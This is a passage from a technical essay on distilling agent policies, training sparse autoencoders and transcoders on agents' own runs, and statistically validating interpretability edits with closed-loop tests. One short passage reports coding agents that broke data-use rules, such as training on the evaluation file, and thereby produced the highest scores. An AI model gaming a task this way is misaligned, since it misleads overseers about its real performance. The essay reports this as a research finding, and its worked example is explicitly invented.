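Researchers have used this method to replace an entire policy with something easier to inspect. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to copy a neural network. It follows DAgger's steps but gives more weight to states where a wrong action could be expensive:

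$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here V(s) is the expected reward if the network acts throughout, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if it takes over after action a. The state's weight is 0.8 if the worst action lowers the chance of success from 90% to 10%, but only 0.02 if that action lowers the chance to 88%.

Bastani and colleagues use a small maze to show that counting errors can select the worse policy. One policy agrees with the expert everywhere except at a single junction, where its mistake loses the entire reward. Another disagrees with the expert almost everywhere but heads for a different exit with nearly as much reward. Plain DAgger ranks the first policy higher because it makes fewer errors.

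VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score on the Atari game Pong, while plain DAgger needed 7,967. The input was the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to these trees either, because their training loss isn't convex.

Good closed-loop results didn't rule out new faults. In a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree played 50 test games perfectly. An automated proof tool then found a fault that the original network did not have: from a starting position near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball.

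Weighting states may not always help. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that trees of the same size played the original Atari Pong about equally well with and without the weighting. They suggest that their expert's estimates of Q may not have been good enough, or that differences in their trees may have mattered. Each test in their trees could compare two quantities, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle, whereas an ordinary tree needs many tests to approximate that comparison. They also limited the number of leaves instead of the depth.

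VIPER's weights would also be hard to use for many language-model agents. If an agent can delete its working files at any moment, the worst action is disastrous in nearly every state, so nearly every state gets a high weight. Weighting states by how much the edited agent's actual mistakes worsen the outcome would be more useful, but estimating that takes many extra runs.

A policy can also earn a high reward without copying the original. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, report that VIPER's explanations succeeded only about 40% of the time on one task in the strategy game StarCraft II. They subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the original and extracted policies' action probabilities. An edited agent needs a similar penalty if the aim is to study the reference agent and not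 just to complete its tasks.

### On-policy distillation

For language models, the equivalent of DAgger is *on-policy distillation*. A small student model writes its own text, and a larger teacher model scores every token. The usual loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat\pi}\left[\sum_t \log \hat\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

where π̂ is the student, π is the teacher and y_{<t} is everything in the transcript before token t. This estimates the *reverse* KL divergence, D_KL(π̂ ‖ π), which averages over the student's choices instead of the teacher's. The difference matters for fidelity. If the teacher picks each of two commands half the time and the student always picks the first, the reverse divergence is only 0.69 nats, while the forward one is infinite.

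*SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that this training can go wrong for agents that use tools. In 800 sampled episodes, the student drifted from its teacher gradually when it only wrote text, but much faster after consecutive failed tool calls. Each failure added a misleading result to the transcript. The teacher's predictions also became less certain and more erratic after these failures, so its scores were a less reliable guide.

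SOD therefore reduces the teacher's influence where the two models disagree most. Let d_k be the average absolute difference between their log-probabilities for the tokens the student wrote in step k. The published formula multiplies the ratios between successive steps, but most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$w_k = \min\left(\frac{d_1 + \epsilon}{d_k + \epsilon},\; 1 + \delta\right)$$

with ε a small constant and δ a limit on how far the weight can rise above 1. If disagreement is four times as high as at the first step, the teacher's scores count for about a quarter as much. The weight rises again if the student recovers.

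Zhong and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 students that could run Python code. The table shows average scores on four maths, science and coding benchmarks. The teacher scored 61.6% on the same benchmarks.

| Training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Fine-tuning on recorded solutions | 9.0% | 25.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.3% | 25.4% |
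| On-policy distillation | 20.0% | 36.3% |
| SOD | 24.2% | 43.0% |

SOD beats ordinary on-policy distillation by 4.2 points for the smaller student, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 20.86%. SOD also includes reinforcement learning, but the larger student still scored 40.8% without it. Ignoring the teacher after the first failed call lowered the larger student's score to 31.9%, below the 34.7% it scored when every step had equal weight. States after a mistake are evidently worth training on, even if the teacher is less reliable there.

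These weights make less sense for an internal edit that is meant to preserve behaviour. If the reference agent would act erratically after three failed calls, a faithful copy should too. Reducing the weight of such states might make training more stable, but the copy would then be least accurate where compounding errors are most likely.

### Blaming early actions for later disagreement

The loss on an agent's own episodes depends both on how it acts in each state and on which states it reaches. Many distillation methods adjust only the action in the current state. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, also adjust earlier choices that led to later disagreement. Their loss is the forward cross-entropy on states the student visits:

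$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_t -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\log \hat\pi(a \mid s_t)\right]$$

The teacher is the same model as the student, but is given extra information such as an error log or a correct solution. Agrawal and colleagues prove that moving the student towards a better teacher with reverse KL can make the student worse, but that a small step with forward cross-entropy improves it under certain conditions. In a two-step task they constructed, ignoring the effect of early choices leaves the expected reward at 1/3, while including it raises the reward to 2/5.

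After five hours of training, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% on science questions with this method and 73.0% with a reverse-KL method. On coding problems, the scores were 48.2% and 46.7%. The two methods differ in both the loss and the treatment of early choices, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped. The model only answered questions and didn't act in an environment, so the gains may not carry over to agents.

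For an internal edit, forward cross-entropy has a drawback when the loss also penalizes early choices for later disagreement with the reference agent. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the reference agent's own uncertainty, so training would push even a perfect copy away from states where the reference agent is unsure what to do. Measuring later disagreement with KL divergence would avoid this, because it is zero for a perfect copy.

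### A proposal for SAEs and transcoders

A substitute can already be trained on its effect on the model's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of SAE in GPT-2. The ordinary kind learned to reconstruct activations. An *end-to-end* SAE learned only to keep the model's next-token probabilities the same, as measured by KL divergence. The third kind learned to do this and also to keep activations in later layers close to the originals.

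| SAE | Active features per token | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, with later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 |

Training on outputs therefore achieved the same result with far fewer features, though it took 2 to 3.5 times as long. All the text came from existing web pages, so these SAEs were never run on text that GPT-2 wrote while they were in place.

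Combining this loss with DAgger gives the following proposed procedure, which none of the experiments above tested on an SAE or transcoder.

1. Train the substitute on the reference agent's recorded states.
2. Run the edited agent on training tasks, and save every observation and transcript.
3. Give the same inputs to the reference agent, and record its activations and action probabilities.
4. Retrain the substitute on the old and new data together.
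5. Repeat, then choose a version by its success on tasks that played no part in the training.

A suitable loss would be

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) + \alpha\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{k}\lVert h^{k} - \hat h^{k}\rVert^2\right]$$

where the average is over all the saved states, h is the activation being replaced and the sum runs over later layers k. The constants α and β set how much reconstruction matters compared with matching the actions.

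OpenVLA's stall would be a good test. If the arm freezes on the first image, which recorded data already contain, the KL term alone might fix the stall. If it freezes halfway through, training on the new states should help too. The reference agent might have to take over at times, as in DAgger's early rounds, because otherwise most of the new data would show a motionless arm.

In the closest result so far, Chen and colleagues got a small gain by requantizing a 2-bit robot policy on states from its own runs. They did this only once and adjusted only how the weights were rounded, which leaves less room for improvement than training a new network.

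### Matching behaviour without matching the mechanism

The main objection to this proposal is that a substitute can learn to produce the right actions by a different method from the original model's. This hardly matters for compression, but an interpretability researcher wants the substitute's features to describe how the original model works.

Suppose one block of a model doubles its input, and a transcoder earlier in the model outputs 7 where the original component would output 10. Given 7, the original block would output 14. But in the reference agent the block receives 10 and outputs 20, so training the block's replacement transcoder to match the reference agent would teach it to turn 7 into 20. The edited agent would behave correctly, but anyone studying the replacement transcoder would conclude that the block nearly triples its input.

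Braun and colleagues found some evidence of this problem in real models. Their purely end-to-end SAE changed later-layer activations much more than an ordinary SAE did, even though the model's predictions were about as good. Adding the later-layer terms reduced the differences to almost the level of an ordinary SAE. That is a good reason to include the terms, but similar activations don't prove that two mechanisms are the same.

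Repeated data can create false mechanisms too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to copy a network that takes the absolute value of each input separately. When 5% of the training examples were the same point, the transcoder developed a feature that detected that point and produced a memorised answer. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, but it suggests a risk for the proposal, since a stalled robot produces hundreds of nearly identical images. Removing near-duplicates before retraining would probably be wise.

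More varied states don't always expose a wrong mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a network that computes a logical formula in two steps. According to the longer blog version, the formula has four yes-or-no inputs, and the cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's values on all 16 combinations, which left no other states to test. But it did so in one step, with no active features in the second layer. Cutting the connection between the two layers reveals the difference, because the cut breaks the original network, while the transcoder's version implies that the connection doesn't matter.

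A reader of the blog post replied that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. That seems mostly right for predicting how an agent will behave in unfamiliar situations, and it favours training on the agent's own runs. A substitute that freezes the robot can't accurately describe how the original moves it, and each new kind of state rules out some false mechanisms. But researchers also use these tools to predict the effect of removing a feature, and for that the intermediate steps have to be right.

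Training can target those steps directly. Olah proposes penalising differences in how the original block and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J v - \hat J v\rVert^2$$

J and Ĵ are the matrices of these responses (the Jacobians), and v is a random direction. In the toy network, this penalty removed the memorised feature. Olah doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, where neurons serve several features at once and some of the responses are side effects.

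A researcher could check whether training on an agent's own runs hides errors by putting the original blocks back one at a time. In the doubling example, restoring the earlier block changes the later transcoder's input from 7 to 10. A transcoder that learned to double would give the correct 20, but one that learned to multiply by 20/7 would give about 29. If restoring original blocks makes the edited agent worse, the remaining substitutes have probably learned to compensate for each other's errors.

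## How should an interpretability tool for agents be validated?

How an interpretability tool should be tested depends on what its developers claim. Recorded activations are enough to test the claim that a feature is active whenever a robot is about to close its gripper. But claims that the feature makes the gripper close, or that an SAE captures what the robot needs for its tasks, are predictions about behaviour, and only closed-loop runs can test them.

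### Tools that only read activations

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* presents MIND, a method that uses SAE features to detect when a robot policy is failing. During monitoring, MIND copies the policy's activations and changes nothing, so its mistakes can't affect how the robot moves. Recorded episodes are therefore a fair test of MIND's monitoring, provided they resemble the tasks the robot will face.

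On four simulated tasks with π0.5, MIND caught 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful episodes. A detector that used the full activations caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. Another detector ignored activations and raised an alarm once an episode had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. It reacted 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for MIND's features.

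If an alarm stops the robot or hands control to another policy, the detector becomes part of the control loop. A false alarm can then make an episode fail that would have succeeded, so the combined system needs closed-loop tests.

A tool can detect failures well and still explain them poorly. When MIND raises an alarm, a language model turns the record of active features into a short diagnosis. The diagnosis identified the correct failure type in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as often as a mechanical rule that used the same record.

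The researchers also tested whether features cause what their names suggest, by holding a feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded activation while the robot ran. For 12 of 14 OpenVLA features named after a direction of movement, at least 92% of the arm's steps then went in that direction, compared with at most 25% without the edit.

In π0.5, the feature for moving along +x predicted that movement well on held-out episodes, but holding it high made the movement less common. The share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. Anyone who relied on the feature's name to steer the robot would have pushed it the wrong way.

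### A protocol for tools that change activations

For a claim about behaviour, the order below starts with cheap tests that can rule out an edit early.

| Step | What it can reveal | Rough cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity hook | Bugs in the code that applies the edit | A few hundred single steps | Proposed |
| Repeated runs of the reference agent | How much results vary without an edit | Several hundred episodes | Established |
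| Action agreement on recorded states | Large errors in single actions | One pass per logged step | Established |
| Action agreement on visited states | Errors that appear only after the edited agent leaves the log | One extra pass per step | Proposed |
| Success in whole episodes | The effect on tasks | Several hundred episodes | Established |
| Success by episode length | Whether damage grows with the horizon | None, if task lengths vary | Proposed |
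| Controls | Whether any disturbance would do the same | 50 or more episodes each | Established |
| Process measures and stricter error limits | Damage that the success rate hides | None beyond the logs | Recent practice |
| Branching tests | Whether errors compound | Many runs from saved states | Proposed |

"Established" means that researchers already use or recommend the step for agents, though many papers leave it out. The proposed steps follow from the theory of compounding errors and from failures in published experiments. Apparently, no accepted standard requires them for an SAE.

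### The identity hook

A hook is code that intercepts an activation and can replace it. An identity hook puts the original activation back, so the agent's output should not change at all. If it does, the hook may be rounding the numbers, reshaping them wrongly or acting at the wrong position in the text.

A second version also runs the SAE, using the scaling edit of Jin and colleagues with α set to 1, which should again change nothing. This tests more of the code but not the SAE's quality, because the edit keeps whatever the SAE fails to capture.

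In a language model, an edit can leave traces in the KV cache even after the researcher switches the edit off. The reference agent should therefore recompute the cache from the transcript before it takes over from the edited agent.

### The noise floor

An unedited agent can give different results when it repeats a task, even if it always picks its most likely token. A server usually processes requests from several users in one batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order can affect the total because computers round after each addition. If a computer rounded each sum to a whole number, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. The differences in a language model are far smaller, but they can change which token the agent picks when two are almost equally likely.

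Fixing the random seed doesn't help with this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of tokens but not the numerical differences between batches. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs also varied with the type and number of graphics cards, and that 32-bit arithmetic made the outputs much more reproducible.

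Servers can avoid batch effects by always adding numbers in the same order, but this is slow. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) reports that it more than doubles response time and cuts the number of requests a server can handle by up to 74%. The paper's system instead pads every batch to a fixed size while the model writes, which also makes outputs repeatable and handles 15 to 324% more requests. Repeatability is guaranteed only with the same hardware, software and number format.

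Repeatable serving is ideal for the identity hook, where any difference means a bug, but it is a poor basis for a noise floor. An agent that repeats itself exactly shows no variation between runs, yet a harmless change in wording could still lead it to act differently.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation by running each agent ten times on the same 500 coding tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and always picking the most likely token did not reduce it.

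In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens before its outputs diverged. In one run, it proposed to search for a particular class, looked in a single file and failed. In the other, it proposed to check the source code, searched the whole directory and succeeded.

Outcomes on individual tasks vary even more between runs than the overall score does. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If tasks vary independently, two runs of this agent would have different outcomes on about 22% of them. So if an edited agent and the reference agent have different outcomes on 22% of tasks, the edit may have had no effect.

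Small tests can mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task on which a new configuration seemed to raise the score by 0.3, but on repeated runs both configurations scored 0.8 every time. In robot simulations, one world model's success rate varied by 26 points between random seeds.

### From single actions to whole episodes

Action agreement on recorded states comes next because it takes little compute and can catch an edit that changes the first action. The researcher should also compare the reference agent with itself. If two runs of the reference agent agree on 99% of actions in the same states, the researcher can't expect an edited agent to reach 100%.

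The researcher then measures agreement on the states the edited agent visits. If agreement is 98% on recorded states and 90% on visited ones, the edited agent is reaching states where it copies the reference agent less closely. It helps to report agreement separately for the steps just after an error, and to flag repeated actions, which can make an unfaithful agent look faithful.

Success over complete tasks should be broken down by length. If the edit adds a constant risk λ of failure per step, then

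$$\frac{S_{\text{edited}}(T)}{S_{\text{reference}}(T)} = (1-\lambda)^T$$

where S(T) is the success rate on tasks of T steps. Suppose the edit lowers success from 90% to 85% on 20-step tasks. On 60-step tasks that the reference agent also completes 90% of the time, the same risk would lower success to about 76%. A much bigger fall would suggest that errors make further errors likelier, although longer tasks may also need different skills. A result on 20-step tasks is weak evidence about 200-step ones in any case.

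### Controls

Removing a feature that matters should do more damage than removing a random feature, and moving the activation along that feature's direction should have more effect than moving it equally far in a random direction. The comparison needs more than one random feature, because random features can differ widely in their effects, as they did in π0.5's action expert.

For an SAE that replaces a whole activation, the equivalent control is random noise of the same size as the reconstruction error:

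$$h' = h + \lVert \hat h - h \rVert\, v$$

where v is a random direction of length 1. If the agent still works with this noise but fails with the SAE, the SAE's errors fall in directions that matter. If both make it fail, the layer may tolerate no disturbance of that size.

Substitution tests also need a control that should fail, such as setting the whole activation to zero. π0.5 kept working when later layers were zeroed, so success with an SAE's reconstruction at one of those layers would be little evidence that the SAE is faithful.

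Claims about particular features need a further check, because retraining an SAE can produce a different set. When Jin and colleagues trained SAEs from different random starts, any two shared at most two of their five top-ranked features. The broader result still held up. In π0.5's action expert, removing the top three features from each of three SAEs, one at a time, lowered success by an average of 67 to 89 points.

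A claim that one training method is better than another therefore needs several SAEs from each method. No general number is available, but research on automatically improving agents gives an idea of the range. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculated that detecting a gap of 3.4 points, the median in nine papers, takes 5 independent runs of each improvement method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on a command-line benchmark.

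### What the success rate hides

The episodes already contain most of the evidence for process measures. A researcher can count retries, steps, tokens and each type of failed call, and compare the routes the agents took. For a robot, the gripper's path and highest speed matter too.

Jang and colleagues recommend reporting the rate of each type of error and the success rate under stricter limits on failed calls. In their worst-affected agent, 4-bit weights raised the number of episodes that hit the ten-failure limit from 5 to 46 out of 456, while the overall success rate barely changed.

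A high score can also come from breaking the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. In 10 of 312 runs, the final program broke the rules on using data, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores. If an edit appears to improve an agent, the researcher should first check that the edit hasn't made the agent break the rules.

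### Branching tests

An edited agent may fail more often because its individual actions are harmful to the task, or because it copes badly with the situations they lead to. Restarting from a saved state can separate these two causes.

The researcher saves a state from the reference agent's run and continues from it in three ways: the reference agent takes every remaining step, the edited agent takes one step and the reference agent takes the rest, or the edited agent takes every remaining step. If a single edited step ruins the task, compounding isn't needed to explain the failure. If one edited step does little harm but leaving the edit on does a lot, most of the harm comes from the later edited steps.

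To measure compounding over an episode, let δ(s) be the cost of one edited step in state s, with the reference agent acting before and after it. Adding δ over the states that the edited agent visits gives its total extra cost exactly, by the handover argument used earlier for recoverability. Adding it over recorded states gives what the cost would be if the edited agent never drifted into new states. The difference is the part due to drift:

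$$\text{compounding} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta(s_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta(s_t)\right]$$

For the line-following robot, suppose again that the reference agent can always return to the line in one step. Over 50 steps, the sum on recorded states is 50 × 1% = 0.5 lost steps. The sum on visited states is 10.9 lost steps, so compounding accounts for 10.4 of them.

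A researcher can save work by branching only where the two agents choose different actions, since δ is zero elsewhere if both are deterministic. Detecting a small effect still takes many runs, such as over 3,800 of each kind to detect that a wrong action lowers success from 90% to 88%. Branching is more practical for large effects or for frequent events, such as failed calls in the next ten steps.

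Saving a state is easy in most simulators. For an agent that uses tools, it means copying the files, the database and the transcript, and it may be impossible when the agent is working on a live website.

A related method finds the steps that caused a loss in a long run. Li, Lee and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, start with a policy that does well in a world model and worse in the real environment. They rerun the episode with the world model's version of events at some steps and the real version at the others. If f(Z) is the reward when the steps in set Z follow the world model, the credit for step t is

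$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \subseteq \{1,\dots,T\} \setminus \{t\}} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big]$$

The credit for step t is its Shapley value, the average gain from correcting it over every possible order of correcting the steps. Suppose correcting step A alone recovers 2 points, correcting step B alone recovers 3, and correcting both recovers 6. Correcting A recovers 2 points if done first and 3 if done second, so A's credit is 2.5. By the same calculation, B's is 3.5.

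Trying every combination of steps is impossible in a long episode, so the method first corrects whole blocks of steps. It discards blocks that make no difference and divides the rest. In one test, the screen went black at 15 steps of a game of Pong, and the policy's score fell from 21 to 15. Only two of the blackouts caused the loss. One was at step 536, but the policy lost the point around step 600. Finding both took at most 156 reruns for episodes of up to 3,000 steps.

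The errors in these tests were artificial, and the "world model" was an unmodified simulator. The method assumes that only a few steps matter and that their effects don't cancel. A researcher could adapt it by switching an internal edit on and off at each step. The adapted method would suit an edit that causes one or two decisive mistakes, but not one that adds a slight risk at every step.

### How many episodes?

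For two agents with success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of independent episodes per agent is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 90% to 85%, n is about 680.

An equivalence test asks the opposite question. The researcher fixes a margin m in advance and tests separately whether the change is above −m and below +m. Both tests succeed when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. If both agents succeed at rate p, an 80% chance of showing this takes

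$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For p = 90% and a margin of 5 points, this is about 620.

| Goal, with a reference agent at 90% | Episodes per agent |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall to 70% | 59 |
| Detect a fall to 80% | 196 |
| Detect a fall to 85% | 683 |
| Show equivalence within 10 points | 154 |
| Show equivalence within 5 points | 617 |
| Show equivalence within 2 points | about 3,850 |

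Fifty episodes per agent are enough to reveal a collapse like OpenVLA's, but they give only about a 12% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 85%. If both agents succeed in 45 of 50 episodes, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −12 to +12 points. The difference is not significant, but that doesn't show the agents are equivalent, because a fall of 10 points would also fit the data.

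Jang and colleagues distinguish between finding no significant difference and showing equivalence. Success rates did not change significantly in any of their ten comparisons, but only seven showed equivalence within 7.5 percentage points. In the other three, the confidence intervals were too wide to establish equivalence. A difference can also be statistically significant even when two agents are equivalent within the chosen margin. With 5,000 episodes per agent, a fall in success from 90% to 88% is significant, but the agents are equivalent within 5 points.

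Running both agents on the same tasks can reduce these numbers. What matters then is how often the outcomes differ within a pair:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[d - (p_1-p_2)^2\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where d is the share of pairs in which exactly one agent succeeds. If the outcomes are unrelated, d is 22% and n is still about 680. If only 8% of pairs differ, n falls to about 240.

Pairing might roughly halve the number of episodes needed if the edit has a similar effect on every task, judging by the coding results from Bjarnason and colleagues. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks, and its score should have varied by 2.1 points between runs if all tasks had been equally hard. It varied by only 1.5 points, so differences between tasks account for about half of the variance, which pairing would remove.

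Repeated runs of one task are not independent samples, because an easy task is easy every time. If each task has k runs, the correlation between runs of a task is ρ, and the two agents get different tasks, the required number of episodes is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With k = 4 and ρ = 0.5, it rises from 680 to 1,700.

Using the same tasks for both agents cancels most of this, but not differences in the edit's effect from task to task. Suppose an edit breaks one tool that 5% of tasks require. A test that runs ten tasks 100 times each has a 60% chance of including no task that requires the tool, while one that runs 200 tasks five times each would almost certainly include some. To account for this variation between tasks, Jang and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's four runs together.

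### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has trained an SAE on one layer of an agent that handles customer requests with tools. The agent succeeds about 90% of the time, and an episode ends after ten failed calls. The researcher wants to claim that the SAE's features capture what the agent uses at this layer. Before any closed-loop run, the researcher sets out the conditions for a pass:

1. With the identity hook, the output is identical in 500 recorded states.
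2. Zeroing the layer lowers success by at least 20 points in 50 episodes.
3. With the SAE's reconstructions in place, the 90% interval for the change in success lies within 5 points of zero.
4. The same is true if episodes with more than two failed calls count as failures.

The test uses 200 tasks held out from SAE training. Each agent runs every task four times, for 800 episodes per agent. The reference agent's runs also provide the noise floor. All the results below are invented.

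The identity hook check passes, and zeroing the layer lowers success to 12%. The two agents choose the same call in 98.4% of recorded states, compared with 99.1% for two runs of the reference agent. In visited states, the two agents agree 95.8% of the time.

The reference agent succeeds in 720 episodes (90%) and the edited agent in 704 (88%). For each task, the researcher subtracts the reference agent's success rate from the edited agent's. These differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, so the standard error of the mean difference is 20/√200 = 1.4 points. The 90% interval for the mean difference is −4.3 to +0.3 points, which meets the third condition.

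When the environment allows at most two failed calls, the success rates are 84% and 76%. The interval for the change is −10.8 to −5.2 points, so the SAE fails. The researcher can still say that the SAE preserves success within 5 points when the environment allows ten failed calls, but can't say that it captures everything the agent uses.

Branching might show why. The researcher restarts from 300 states in which the edited agent has just made a failed call that the reference agent would have avoided. The rest of the episode contains 0.2 failed calls on average if the reference agent takes over, compared with 1.1 if the edited agent continues. The edited agent is mostly failing to learn from error messages, perhaps because the SAE's training data contained few of them. The researcher could retrain the SAE on such states, but would then need new tasks for the next test.

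### When episodes are expensive

Running 1,600 episodes for every SAE may cost more than most researchers can afford. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that one coding job cost $0.08 per run with one agent program and $1.86 with another, using the same model, so 1,600 runs would cost about $130 or $3,000. These figures are only a rough guide because internal edits require researchers to run the model themselves.

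A staged design avoids running the full test on poor edits. After the identity-hook and recorded-state checks, the researcher runs the edited agent for 50 episodes and rejects it if it succeeds in fewer than 38. If its true success rate is 60%, this rule rejects it about 99% of the time. If its true rate is 90%, the rule rejects it only about once in 1,000 tests. An edited agent with a true rate of 85% usually passes, so the full test is still necessary.

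Stopping a test early for success can make a bad edit more likely to pass, because someone who checks the results after every 50 episodes has many chances to see an interval that passes by chance. A design that allows early success therefore needs stricter limits at each check. Stopping early for failure doesn't carry this risk.

The same problem arises when a researcher tests many features. Out of 20 features that do nothing, one on average will seem to have an effect at the 5% level. The researcher can deal with this by screening all the features on one set of tasks and retesting the best few on another, which takes a modest number of extra runs.

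For physical robots and tasks that take hours, even one full comparison may be impractical. A researcher can then test only for large effects and limit the claim to those. If the reference and edited agents each succeed in 45 of 50 runs, the result rules out a very large drop in success rate, but not a drop of 10 percentage points.
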